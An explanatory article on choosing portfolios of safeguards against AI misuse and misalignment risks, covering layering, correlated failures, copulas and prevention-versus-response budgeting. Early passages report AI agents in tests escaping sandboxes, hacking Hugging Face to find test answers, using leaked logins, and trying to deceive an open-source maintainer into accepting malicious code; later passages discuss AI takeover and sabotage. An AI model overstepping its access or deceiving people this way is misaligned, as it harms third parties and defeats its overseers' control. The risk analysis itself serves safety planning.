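# Portfolios of safeguards against correlated AI risks: diversification, prevention and mitigation

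## What a portfolio of safeguards is

A portfolio of safeguards is the whole set of measures that a government, company or funder pays for to reduce harm, judged by what they achieve together. Criminals can use AI systems for fraud, hacking or weapons work, and the systems can also malfunction or act outside their instructions. Each of these risks has many possible safeguards, from filters inside a model to stockpiles of medicine, and no budget covers them all. Choosing safeguards as a set means considering what each one adds to the rest. This can lead to different purchases than ranking measures individually and buying the top ones, because two measures may do the same job or fail for the same reason, and one measure may help against several risks.

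### One budget, two risks

Suppose a public agency has 30 million dollars and is responsible for two risks. One is an epidemic that someone starts with the help of an AI system. The other is a wave of computer break-ins by AI agents, which are systems that use software tools and take many steps towards a goal with little supervision.

The evidence for the epidemic risk is indirect. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also stress that such scores are hard to turn into an estimate of real danger, since an attacker still has to get equipment and materials and carry out the work.

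Agents have already broken into outside systems, on a small scale and during tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with their usual safeguards off, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One agent had inferred that the test answers might be there. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s powerful AI agents ran amok and hacked multiple services*, the agents also entered four outside accounts using login details exposed online. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, disclosed that agents in one of its tests had tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute reported no real-world harm. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), the institute's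 researchers had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their filters.

The agency could guard against the epidemic by paying for filters that stop AI models from answering dangerous requests, screening of synthetic DNA orders, or disease surveillance and antiviral drugs. It could guard against the break-ins by paying for sealed test environments, a search for exposed login details, or a way to detect a stray AI agent and cut off its access.

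To compare them, it needs a common measure, usually expected loss: the chance of a harmful event multiplied by the loss if the event happens. A 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that would cost 1,000 billion dollars is an expected loss of 10 billion dollars a year. The table uses invented figures to show how spending might lower the expected loss from each risk. For scale, IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* puts the average cost of an AI-enabled data breach at 6 million dollars, so the 10-billion-dollar wave of break-ins in the table would cost as much as about 1,700 average breaches.

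| Spending on the risk (million dollars) | Yearly chance of the epidemic | Expected loss (billion dollars) | Yearly chance of the wave of break-ins | Expected loss (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 6 | 20% | 2 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 4 | 10% | 1 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 3 | 5% | 0.5 |

Spending on either risk has diminishing returns. The first 10 million dollars spent on the epidemic reduces its expected loss by 4 billion, the next 10 million by 2 billion, and the last by only 1 billion. The agency minimizes the total expected loss by putting each successive 10 million where it reduces the loss most, which means spending 20 million on the epidemic and 10 million on the break-ins. That leaves an expected loss of 6 billion, compared with 8 billion if it spent everything on the epidemic, the larger risk.

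So an agency that cares only about averages already has a reason to spread its money, but only because returns diminish. If every 10 million dollars instead reduced the epidemic loss by 3 billion and the loss from break-ins by 1.5 billion, however much the agency had already spent, the best plan would be to spend everything on the epidemic.

Expected loss is less informative for rare, large events, though. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim et al., 2018) calls expected consequences informative for large populations and for individual risk "but not otherwise". A country with thousands of burglaries a year can plan around the average burglary, but an epidemic either happens or doesn't, so the actual loss is never the expected 10 billion.

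Risk aversion means weighting large losses more than in proportion to their size. A risk-averse agency would rather accept a certain loss of, say, 15 billion than face a 1% chance of losing 1,000 billion, even though the average loss from the gamble is only 10 billion. One crude way to express this is to square every loss before averaging. Even the third 10 million spent on the epidemic then achieves over thirty times as much as the first 10 million spent on the break-ins, so the whole budget goes to the epidemic. Here risk aversion shifts money towards whichever risk has the largest possible loss, whereas in investing it is the standard argument for spreading money.

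### Prevention and mitigation

Safeguards reduce expected loss in two ways. Prevention lowers the chance that a harmful event starts, and mitigation lowers the harm once it has started. DNA screening is prevention, while surveillance and antivirals are mitigation. A sealed test environment prevents a break-in by an AI agent, and cutting off the agent's access limits the damage if one happens.

Whether a measure is prevention or mitigation depends on whether it takes effect before or after the event, not on when the money is spent. An antiviral that a laboratory develops years before any outbreak is still mitigation. The classification also depends on what counts as the event. DNA screening is mitigation if the event is an AI model giving out dangerous instructions, but prevention if the event is the release of a pathogen. In the agency's case, the events are the release and the first unauthorised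 entry. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) split what follows prevention into response and resilience, but concede that the boundaries "aren't crisp" and that one activity may help at several stages.

Much writing on AI uses the word "mitigation" for every safeguard. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines a mitigation as an action that reduces "the likelihood or impact of a risk", and collects 831 of them from 13 frameworks. Its catalogue includes board oversight, protection for whistleblowers and model alignment. Of the 23 subcategories, incident response and recovery most clearly fits the narrower sense of the word. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extends the catalogue with actions that organisations took after real AI incidents, and also uses the word broadly. Aven and colleagues likewise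 treat risk mitigation as a synonym for risk reduction.

Disaster planners use "mitigation" more strictly. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017), from the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, limits the word to lessening the adverse impacts of a hazardous event, and warns that climate policy uses it for cutting emissions, which means acting on the source. Even that glossary draws the line between prevention and mitigation differently than the agency would, since UNDRR's *Prevention* includes building designs that keep a critical building working through an earthquake. From here on, "mitigation" has the narrower meaning, and "safeguard" or "measure" covers everything. The distinction matters for a budget because a list of 831 undifferentiated "mitigations" could leave its reader unable to tell whether any money remains for when prevention fails.

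### Two things called diversification

People recommend "diversification" of safeguards in two senses, each with different arithmetic behind it. Suppose ten measures each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, so one measure's failure doesn't change the others' chances.

Spreading means using each of the ten measures against a different risk. Suppose each failure allows a loss of 10 billion dollars. The expected total loss is then ten times 10% of 10 billion, or 10 billion dollars. There is a 65% chance that at least one measure fails, but only a one in ten billion chance that all ten fail together and the loss reaches 100 billion. A single measure guarding against a single loss of 100 billion would have the same expected loss, but a 10% chance of losing the full 100 billion. Spreading therefore makes the worst outcome very unlikely without changing the expected loss.

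Layering means stacking all ten measures against one risk, so that harm occurs only if every one fails. Engineers call this defence in depth. The failure probabilities then multiply. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use this example to explain why safety researchers favour layering: ten techniques that each fail one time in ten fail together with a probability of 0.0000000001, far better than one technique that fails one time in a hundred. If the harm would cost 100 billion dollars, the expected loss is ten dollars.

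The expected loss of ten dollars depends on the techniques failing independently. Dung and Mai also consider the opposite extreme, in which each technique fails exactly when the others do. The chance of harm is then 10%, as if there were only one technique, and the expected loss rises to 10 billion dollars. If the ten measures against ten separate risks also failed together, the expected loss would stay at 10 billion, but there would be a 10% chance of losing 100 billion at once. Correlation is the tendency of events to occur together more or less often than chance would produce. When failures tend to occur together, the range of outcomes widens for both kinds of diversification, but the average loss rises only when techniques are layered against the same risk.

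A portfolio can also be diverse in one sense and narrow in the other. If the agency bought only filters, DNA screening, surveillance and antivirals, it would have several layers of protection against an epidemic but none against break-ins. If it instead bought one measure for every risk it could name, the failure of any one measure would leave it unprotected against that risk.

### Three sources of interdependence

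Risks are interdependent when nobody can judge them one at a time. This can happen in three ways, which are easy to confuse because they all make ranking measures separately unreliable.

Statistical correlation means that events or failures tend to coincide, often through a common cause. Tests in 2026 provide a clear example. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and gained access to real organisations. OpenAI and Meta then reported the same type of breakout. Help Net Security and IBM between them name one outside firm, Irregular, that was involved in testing for all three companies, and in each case a misconfigured environment had let the models out. The three companies' sealed environments were therefore not three separate safeguards.

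When risks share a budget, the right amount to spend on one depends on the returns from spending on the others, even if their causes are unrelated. In the table above, a cheaper method of DNA screening might make it best to move money from break-ins to the epidemic, or it might free some for break-ins, and the agency could not tell which by studying epidemics alone. This dependence arises from the spending decision and would disappear if the budget were unlimited.

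The remaining source is a measure that acts on several risks. Suppose 10 million dollars would buy a monitoring system that watches how people and agents use AI models, and that it would cut the expected loss from the epidemic by 3 billion and from the break-ins by 2.5 billion. It ranks below the measure that saves 4 billion on the epidemic list and below the one that saves 3 billion on the break-in list, but it saves 5.5 billion in all, more than either of those measures. Some measures also reduce risks that don't involve AI. Bengio and colleagues observe that better disease defences help against biological threats whether or not anyone used AI to create them.

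Such effects can also be harmful. Aven and colleagues define a risk trade-off as an intervention against one risk that increases another or shifts it to other people. Broad restrictions on the hacking abilities of AI models may be an example because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, defenders use many of the same methods as attackers, including automated searches for software flaws. A restriction that looked good when judged only on misuse could slightly weaken every organisation's defences.

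### Where the idea comes from and where the comparison with finance fails

The modern financial treatment of portfolios starts with Harry Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952). Markowitz, an American economist, began from a rule that he meant to reject, which was that an investor should simply seek the highest expected return. Write $X_i$ for the share of the money in security $i$ and $R_i$ for its expected return. The portfolio's return is

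$$R = \sum_i X_i R_i, \qquad \sum_i X_i = 1, \quad X_i \ge 0.$$

Because $R_i$ stays the same however much the investor buys, this weighted average is highest when all the money goes into the security with the largest $R_i$. Under this rule, no diversified portfolio is better than the best undiversified one. Markowitz thought diversification was plainly sensible, so he rejected the rule and proposed that investors weigh expected return against variance, the average squared distance of the return from its expected value.

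A portfolio's variance depends partly on how its holdings are correlated. Markowitz gave the example of a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which is less well diversified than one of the same size that mixes railways with utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in the same industry tend to do badly together. When holdings move together strongly, returns stay widely dispersed no matter how many holdings the investor owns, a limit he named the "law of the average covariance" in *Markowitz Revisited* (1976). The same lesson applies to safeguards, so ten alignment techniques that share a weakness are poorly diversified in the same way as the sixty railway securities.

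Other parts of portfolio theory transfer badly. Markowitz could treat returns as fixed because an ordinary investor's purchases hardly move the market. But an agency that keeps funding DNA screening will eventually have screened nearly everything, and further funding will then achieve little. These diminishing returns give the agency a reason to spread its money even if it ignores variance, which is the investor's only reason to diversify.

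Safeguards are also not traded, so there is no market price that pools other people's judgements of what a measure is worth, and an agency cannot sell a safeguard it chose by mistake. More important, an investor who leaves a share out of a portfolio neither gains nor loses when its price changes. An agency can choose which risks to reduce but not which to hold, so if it leaves out break-ins, it still carries the full 5 billion dollars of expected loss.

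Markowitz suggested using observed past returns as tentative estimates and then correcting them by judgement. Safeguards leave no comparable record, because a year without an epidemic looks the same whether screening worked or nobody attempted an attack. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well AI safeguards perform across real uses, and describe studies of how far AI helps people to make weapons as rare, expensive and legally constrained.

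The last difference is that some of the harms at issue here allow no recovery. Variance measures a loss as a deviation from the average, and investors can ride out deviations because there is usually another year in which to recover. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that on many moral views human extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involved, because it would also prevent every future generation from existing. In finance, a loss that makes recovery impossible is called ruin, and averaging over time offers no protection from it. If the yearly chance of ruin is 1%, the chance of it happening within fifty years is about 40%, and the good years before it do not make up for the loss.

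## How correlation weakens diversification

Dung and Mai's two cases, ten techniques that fail independently and ten that always fail together, are extremes. Where a real portfolio falls between them depends on how strong the correlation is and what form it takes.

### What a group of correlated risks is worth

In spreading, each risk causes its own loss. Suppose an agency carries $n$ risks whose losses all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of losses has the same correlation coefficient $\rho$. The covariance of two losses is the average product of their deviations from their means, and $\rho$ is the covariance divided by $\sigma^2$. It is 1 if the deviations are always equal and 0 if the losses are unrelated.

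The variance of the average loss is the sum of all $n^2$ covariances, divided by $n^2$. Of these, $n$ are the covariance of a risk with itself, which is just $\sigma^2$, and the other $n(n-1)$ are $\rho\sigma^2$. So

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right).$$

As $n$ grows, the $1/n$ terms vanish but $\rho\sigma^2$ remains. This is Markowitz's law of the average covariance in its simplest form.

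With $m$ independent risks the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent risks that the correlated group is worth:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Medo, Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification*, call this the effective portfolio size, but "effective number" is a handier name for safeguards. With $\rho = 0.3$, ten risks are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to 3.0. The effective number stays below $1/\rho$, or 3.3, however many risks the agency adds. Cutting the correlation to 0.2 would raise the effective number of the original ten to 3.6, more than any number of risks can reach at 0.3.

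In the earlier example of ten measures against ten $10 billion losses, the standard deviation of the total loss (the square root of its variance) is about $9.5 billion if the failures are independent. It rises to $18 billion at a correlation of 0.3 and $30 billion if the measures always fail together.

Medo and colleagues checked the formula on the thirty companies of the Dow Jones index, using daily prices from 2004 to 2007. The average correlation between two stocks was 0.32, which makes the thirty equivalent to about 2.9 uncorrelated stocks. Dividing the variance of a typical stock by the variance of the index, a method that doesn't use correlations, gave 3.3. The number also varied widely over time. For twenty of the stocks, it fell to two around the crash of October 1987, when investors most needed diversification, and peaked at almost seven in 1994.

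They also found that, in a simulated series of bets with a true correlation of 0.2, overestimating the correlation cost the investor little, but underestimating it cost a lot. An investor who assumed the bets were independent staked too much and could lose money even though the bets were favourable. An agency makes a similar mistake when it wrongly believes its safeguards are independent and accepts risks that it would otherwise refuse.

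Diversification also depends on which risks are correlated with each other. Medo and colleagues show that the effective numbers of independent risks in unrelated groups add up. Ten risks in a single group with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.7 independent risks. Split into two groups of five, with the same correlation within each group and none between them, they are equivalent to 4.5. Adding copies does not help. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026) shows that an average of identical trading signals is as noisy as a single signal, however many are averaged.

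### Layers that fail together

When safeguards are stacked in layers, correlation also raises the average loss. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time fail together 0.1% of the time if they are independent. They can be dependent in many ways, and two simple forms of dependence lead to quite different recommendations.

The beta-factor model comes from nuclear engineering. Engineers split each component's failures into those peculiar to it and those from a common cause that disables every component at once. The share with a common cause is $\beta$. If each of $k$ layers fails with probability $q$, the chance of joint failure is approximately

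$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^k.$$

Suppose each safeguard fails 10% of the time ($q = 0.1$) and a tenth of those failures have a common cause ($\beta = 0.1$). The common cause then occurs 1% of the time, and each safeguard fails for its own reasons 9% of the time. All three safeguards in a portfolio would therefore fail together with probability $0.01 + 0.09^3$, or about 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% expected if their failures were independent. Adding more safeguards would not bring this below 1%, because the common cause defeats all of them. Halving $\beta$ would reduce it to 0.59% with the same three safeguards.

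Researchers still use the beta factor to compare models of how components fail. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) compares 31 such models by calibrating them all to the same beta factor for pairs of components. Engineers often score $\beta$ from a checklist instead of measuring it. In one method, described in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, an assessor grades the design on eight factors, adds up the points and divides by 51,000. The worst grade on every factor gives a $\beta$ of 0.3, and the best gives 0.001. If each layer fails 10% of the time, the chance that all layers fail together can't fall below 3% with the worst grades, or 0.01% with the best. Nobody has a comparable checklist for AI safeguards, backed by decades of plant records, though researchers have begun to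 measure how often AI models make the same errors.

In the two-regime model, conditions are ordinary in nine situations out of ten, and each safeguard then fails 5% of the time. In the tenth, conditions are bad, perhaps because an attacker has found a technique that none of the designers anticipated, and each safeguard fails 55% of the time. Failures are independent within each regime, so no single event disables every safeguard. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time on average, since $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 0.1$, so testing the safeguards one at a time would reveal nothing unusual. The chance that two given safeguards both fail is $0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.55^2$, or 3.25%, which gives a correlation of 0.25. All three fail together about 1.7% of the time, nearly always in the bad regime. Medo and colleagues also use a hidden state that shifts every asset's odds,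 which lets them build artificial assets with any chosen correlation.

| Number of layers, each failing 10% of the time | Joint failure if independent | Beta-factor model (a tenth of failures shared) | Two-regime model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 3.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 1.68% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.92% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 0.03% |

In the two columns on the right, the two-regime portfolio is more dangerous than the common-cause portfolio with two or three layers, but some forty times safer with ten. Extra layers keep reducing its risk because each one holds 45% of the time even in bad conditions. An agency facing a common cause should stop adding layers after the third and address the cause. In the two-regime case it can keep adding them, though each new layer removes about half of the remaining risk instead of nine-tenths.

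### Why one correlation figure is not enough

The pairwise correlation is only 0.09 in the beta-factor column, against 0.25 in the two-regime column, but with ten layers the beta-factor portfolio does much worse. The models differ even at the same correlation. If 27% of failures had a common cause, the beta-factor model would also have a correlation of 0.25, but three layers would fail together 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% in the two-regime model. Lagos and Ávila find the same problem in reliability engineering, where failure models matched on every pair of components still give different probabilities for larger joint failures.

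Correlation summarises how two quantities move together over their whole range, but a buyer of safeguards cares about the cases where everything goes wrong at once. Most of the data come from other cases.

Statisticians describe the full pattern of dependence with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. If $F(x)$ is the chance that one quantity is at most $x$, and $G(y)$ the chance that another is at most $y$, then a copula $C$ gives the chance of both as $C(F(x), G(y))$. $F$ and $G$ describe how each quantity behaves alone, and $C$ captures everything about how they depend on each other. If the two quantities are independent, $C$ is the product $F(x)G(y)$.

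Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, drew 5,000 pairs of values from each of two joint distributions. In both distributions, each value followed the same bell curve and the correlation was about 0.7. One used the Gaussian copula, the pattern of dependence found in the ordinary multivariate bell curve, and the other used the Gumbel copula, in which very high values tend to occur together. Both values were more than two standard deviations above average in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs. At three standard deviations, the counts were 1 and 5.

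The gap keeps widening further out. Tail dependence is the chance that one quantity is extreme given that the other is, in the limit as "extreme" becomes rarer and rarer:

$$\lambda = \lim_{q \to 1} P\big(Y \text{ is above its } q\text{-quantile} \mid X \text{ is above its } q\text{-quantile}\big).$$

For the Gaussian copula, the tail dependence coefficient $\lambda$ is zero at any correlation below 1. If the correlation is 0.7 and $X$ is two standard deviations above its mean, $Y$ will be 1.4 above on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and has a 20% chance of being at least as extreme as $X$. If $X$ is five above, $Y$ averages 3.5 with the same spread, and the chance drops to 2%. For the Gumbel copula that Donnelly and Embrechts plotted, $\lambda$ is $2 - \sqrt{2}$, or 0.59, so even far into the tail, $Y$ is extreme about 59% of the time that $X$ is.

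Now let $X$ and $Y$ be the strains on two safeguards, each of which breaks when its strain exceeds some level. In the Gaussian case, strengthening both safeguards also makes their failures closer to independent. In the Gumbel case, when one of two very strong safeguards breaks, the other also breaks more than half the time. An agency could hardly tell which case it was in from tests under moderate strain.

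Finance ran into this before 2008. Banks pooled loans and sold claims on the pool in slices, known as collateralised debt obligations. Defaults hit the lowest slice first, and typically a fifth of the pool had to default before the top slice lost anything. The lower slices were in effect layers of protection, thick enough for a pool of middling loans to yield a top slice with the best possible credit rating. That protection was only as good as the assumption about how defaults cluster. For each company $i$ the standard model had an asset value

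$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $Z$ is a market factor common to all companies, $\varepsilon_i$ is the company's own luck, both follow bell curves, and the company defaults if $Z_i$ falls too low. This is a Gaussian copula with a single correlation for every pair, and so with no tail dependence. Donnelly and Embrechts report that the three main rating agencies had all adopted it by the end of 2004.

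Researchers warned about the Gaussian copula years before the financial crisis. In 2001 Malevergne and Sornette found, in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, that most pairs of currencies and of major stocks fitted it, but that the same data could not rule out an alternative with tail dependence. For highly correlated assets, they calculated that the Gaussian version could miss three out of five joint extremes. *Credit models and the crisis* (2009) recounts further warnings its authors published in 2006. The model had also failed in practice before the crisis. In May 2005 Ford and General Motors were unexpectedly downgraded, and traders who had used the model to offset one slice against another lost money on both positions.

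People kept using the model anyway. For *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) interviewed financial modellers before and after the crisis. Four of the five who gave a view of the model before the crisis were critical, including some who had helped to develop it. It stayed in use because accountants and risk controllers used it too. A trader with a different model had trouble getting a trade approved, or getting credit for its first-day profit, which counted towards bonuses.

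How much the copula is to blame for the crisis is disputed. Donnelly and Embrechts, writing partly to defend their profession, blame lax lending, conflicts of interest at the rating agencies and a widespread belief that house prices could only rise. They concede that many companies would have avoided the top-rated slices had they tested the prices with a copula that allows for clustering. Both points seem right, since a different copula would not have stopped the bad lending but could have shown how little protection there was. Later data also fit the warnings. *A Copula Approach on the Dynamics of Statistical Dependencies* (2011) found stronger tail dependence among US stocks from October 2008 to February 2010, though with very large fluctuations.

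### When spreading makes large losses likelier

So far spreading has at worst been useless. If losses have heavy enough tails, it can do harm even when the risks are independent.

The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds $x$ times the smallest possible loss is $x^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. At $\alpha = 1$, doubling the threshold halves the chance of exceeding it. Losses between 1 and 2 billion dollars then contribute as much to the average as losses between 2 and 4 billion, or between 4 and 8, and because there are infinitely many such bands, the average is infinite. It is also infinite for any smaller $\alpha$.

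*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that for independent Pareto losses with infinite mean, a weighted average of several losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given threshold above the minimum. Suppose the smallest possible loss is 1 billion dollars, and an insurer can carry either all of one such risk or half of each of two. The chance of losing more than 10 billion is 10% with one risk and 11.5% with two halves. Splitting cuts the insurer's share of each loss in half but doubles the number of losses it is exposed to, and with tails this heavy the second effect is larger.

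*Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) traces this idea to work by Eugene Fama in 1965. Ibragimov proved the inequality for another family of infinite-mean distributions in 2005. Chen and colleagues also proved that no such inequality can hold at every threshold if the average loss is finite, whatever the dependence between the risks.

Real losses have an upper limit because there is only so much to destroy, which weakens the theorem without making it irrelevant. If each loss in the example is capped at 1,000 billion dollars, the chance of losing more than 10 billion is still 11.5% with half of each of two risks and 10% with one whole risk. But sharing reduces the chance of losing the full 1,000 billion from one in a thousand to one in a million, because both losses must reach the cap. Whether spreading helps therefore depends on how large a loss would bankrupt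 the insurer. An insurer that would go bankrupt at 10 billion is safer keeping a single risk, while one that only the full loss would bankrupt is safer sharing.

All this concerns how losses are shared, as when insurers pool catastrophes or countries agree to compensate one another. It is not an argument against stacking layers of safeguards. The conclusion also reverses for gains, and Chen and colleagues give research and development as an example. A funder who expects a few enormous successes among many failures therefore has a reason to spread its grants, even without diminishing returns.

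### Negative correlation and measures that trade one risk for another

Correlation can also be negative, in which case diversification reduces risk more than it would under independence. Two investments with a correlation of $-1$ cancel each other's fluctuations completely. If two layered safeguards each fail 10% of the time but never at the same time, no harm gets past both, even though their correlation is only $-0.11$. A buyer can aim for this by choosing a second safeguard to catch the cases the first one misses.

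Negative correlation is hard to achieve on a large scale. A variance cannot be negative, so $1 + (n-1)\rho$ cannot be either, and a common correlation among $n$ items cannot be lower than $-1/(n-1)$. That limit is $-0.5$ for three items and $-0.1$ for eleven. *Isotropic Correlation Models for the Cross-Section of Equity Returns* (2024) notes that uniform negative correlation therefore cannot exist in arbitrarily large portfolios. Thirty safeguards cannot all cover for one another's weaknesses to any great extent, though three may.

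Negative dependence also arises when a measure pushes two risks in opposite directions, which is a risk trade-off as Aven and colleagues define it. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, may involve such a trade-off. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques which give people fine-grained control over an AI system can lower the risk that the system seizes power while raising the risk that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe. The paper treats the size of the effect as an empirical question and does not conclude that alignment work should stop. It recommends looking for techniques that prevent a takeover without providing such detailed control. If the argument holds, misuse is the larger worry if alignment succeeds and takeover is the larger worry if it fails, so spending to reduce both risks hedges against uncertainty about whether alignment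 will succeed.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes a different side effect, in which work that improves a safety measurement may also make AI systems more capable in general and so bring on other dangers sooner. It proposes that researchers report effects on capabilities alongside safety results and show that total risk has gone down. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists more conflicts of this kind, including West and Aydin's "Alignment Paradox", in which the methods that align a language model also give attackers something to exploit.

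The harm from a measure's side effects depends on the rest of the portfolio. Suppose the agency with 30 million dollars is considering a measure that would cut its expected loss from the epidemic by 4 billion dollars but raise the yearly chance of a wave of break-ins by a fifth. If the agency has spent nothing on preventing break-ins, that chance rises from 50% to 60%, which adds 1 billion to the expected loss and leaves a net gain of 3 billion. If it has already spent 10 million on preventing them, the chance rises from 20% to 24%, which adds 0.4 billion and leaves a net gain of 3.6 billion.

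### What a measure adds to the set

The worth of a measure is therefore the expected loss with the rest of the portfolio in place, minus the expected loss once the measure joins it. Writing $L(S)$ for the loss under a set of measures $S$, the worth of measure $m$ is

$$E[L(S)] - E[L(S \cup \{m\})].$$

A measure's value depends on the set of measures $S$. Thirty candidate measures can form over a billion sets, so choosing among them soon requires calculation.

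A less reliable safeguard can be a better purchase than a more reliable one if its failures are unrelated to those of the safeguards already in place. For example, an agency might have two safeguards against a harm that would cost 100 billion dollars. Each fails 10% of the time, and a tenth of their failures have a common cause, so both fail 1.81% of the time and the expected loss is 1.81 billion dollars. Adding a third safeguard that also fails 10% of the time and is open to the same common cause reduces the expected loss to 1.07 billion. Adding one that fails 50% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, reduces it to 0.91 billion.

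However, a safeguard's failure rate is much easier to check than its independence. Suppose the agency suspects that the less reliable safeguard would also fail whenever the common cause occurred. If it thinks the probability of this is above about one in three, that safeguard loses its advantage and the agency should buy the more reliable one.

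## The case for strengthening every layer of defence

Choosing safeguards that act at different times can help ensure that they fail for different reasons. A filter on an AI model and a stockpile of antivirals have little in common, so whatever defeats the filter may leave the antivirals intact. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the best-developed case for funding safeguards at every stage of a disaster. They consider human extinction from any cause, and their argument rests on a short formula.

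### Three layers and one formula

On their account, a risk has to go through three stages to cause extinction. It must start to do damage, the damage must grow to a global scale, and the global catastrophe must then kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. Prevention guards the first stage, response the second and resilience the third. The probability that a given risk causes extinction in some period, say by 2100, is

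$$p = c \cdot g \cdot e.$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, $g$ is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and $e$ is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

The three numbers multiply, so a measure's effect on $p$ depends on the proportion by which it cuts one of them. Suppose $c$ is 50%, $g$ is 20% and $e$ is 1%, so that $p$ is 0.1%. Cutting $c$ by ten percentage points lowers $p$ to 0.08%, while cutting $e$ by half a point lowers it to 0.05%, because that halves $e$. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times a given amount of money could halve each number.

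Halving any layer's failure probability halves $p$, but getting from 100% to 50% may be much harder than getting from 2% to 1%. A layer that fails nearly every time may therefore be a poor place to spend money, even though it looks most in need of it. Their example is a large asteroid. Once it has struck, a global catastrophe is almost certain and there may be little anyone can do about it, so they would spend nothing on a futile response. They would put the money into finding and deflecting asteroids and securing food production.

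They also sort risks by how each one gets past each layer. One of their five examples is an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. They class its origin as "unseen" because the small group that causes the harm is unaware of the danger. The harm then grows by "leverage", in a few very large steps, though they allow that it might instead cascade rapidly. In the last stage it is an "agency" risk, because the AI system is deliberately trying to reach everyone.

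The first label no longer fits well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names sabotage by misaligned AI systems as a danger to plan for, which in the 2020 scheme is closer to an accident risk, one that people foresee but don't intend. The other two labels still matter for a budget. A leverage risk offers few chances to respond, although blocking even one step would help a lot. An adversary can also anticipate its victims' survival plans. An engineered pandemic, by contrast, spreads in many steps and may miss isolated communities. If $g$ and $e$ are both close to 100% for a hostile AI system and hard to change, then under the asteroid rule most of the money for that risk should go to prevention. In that case, the general advice to fund all three layers may not apply to the AI risk that worries people most.

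### When a budget should be split

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding all three layers when each has a decent chance of stopping a risk. They argue that returns diminish, so once the cheap improvements to one layer have been made, spending on another becomes just as worthwhile. They add that this tends to hold only when the budget is large enough to cover those cheap improvements.

They don't specify how failure falls with spending, so an example needs an assumption. Suppose that spending $x$ on a layer multiplies its failure probability by $(1+x)^{-a}$, where $a$ is 0.5 for prevention, 1 for response and 1.5 for resilience, and that the budget is 12 units. The share of the original risk that remains is

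$$(1+x_1)^{-0.5}\,(1+x_2)^{-1}\,(1+x_3)^{-1.5}, \qquad x_1+x_2+x_3 = 12.$$

Spending slightly more on a layer cuts this by a proportion $a/(1+x)$ per unit of money. At the best split, that proportion is the same for every layer, since otherwise moving money between layers would help. So $1+x$ is proportional to $a$. The three values of $1+x$ add up to 15, so they are 2.5, 5 and 7.5.

| Plan | Prevention | Response | Resilience | Share of original risk left |
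|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 0.62% |
| Best split without prevention | 0 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 0.73% |
| Equal split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.80% |
| Everything on resilience | 0 | 0 | 12 | 2.1% |
| Everything on prevention | 12 | 0 | 0 | 28% |

The starting values of $c$, $g$ and $e$ determine how large the risk is but don't affect the best way to split the budget. The split depends on how the three respond to spending and, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say it should, on the size of the budget. The first half unit goes entirely to resilience, and prevention gets nothing until the budget passes 3 units. Above that, the best split funds all three layers.

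The second row gives the principle less support. Dropping the least responsive layer altogether does little harm and gives a better result than an equal split. The example is a strong argument against putting everything in one layer, but a rather weak one for always including the last layer.

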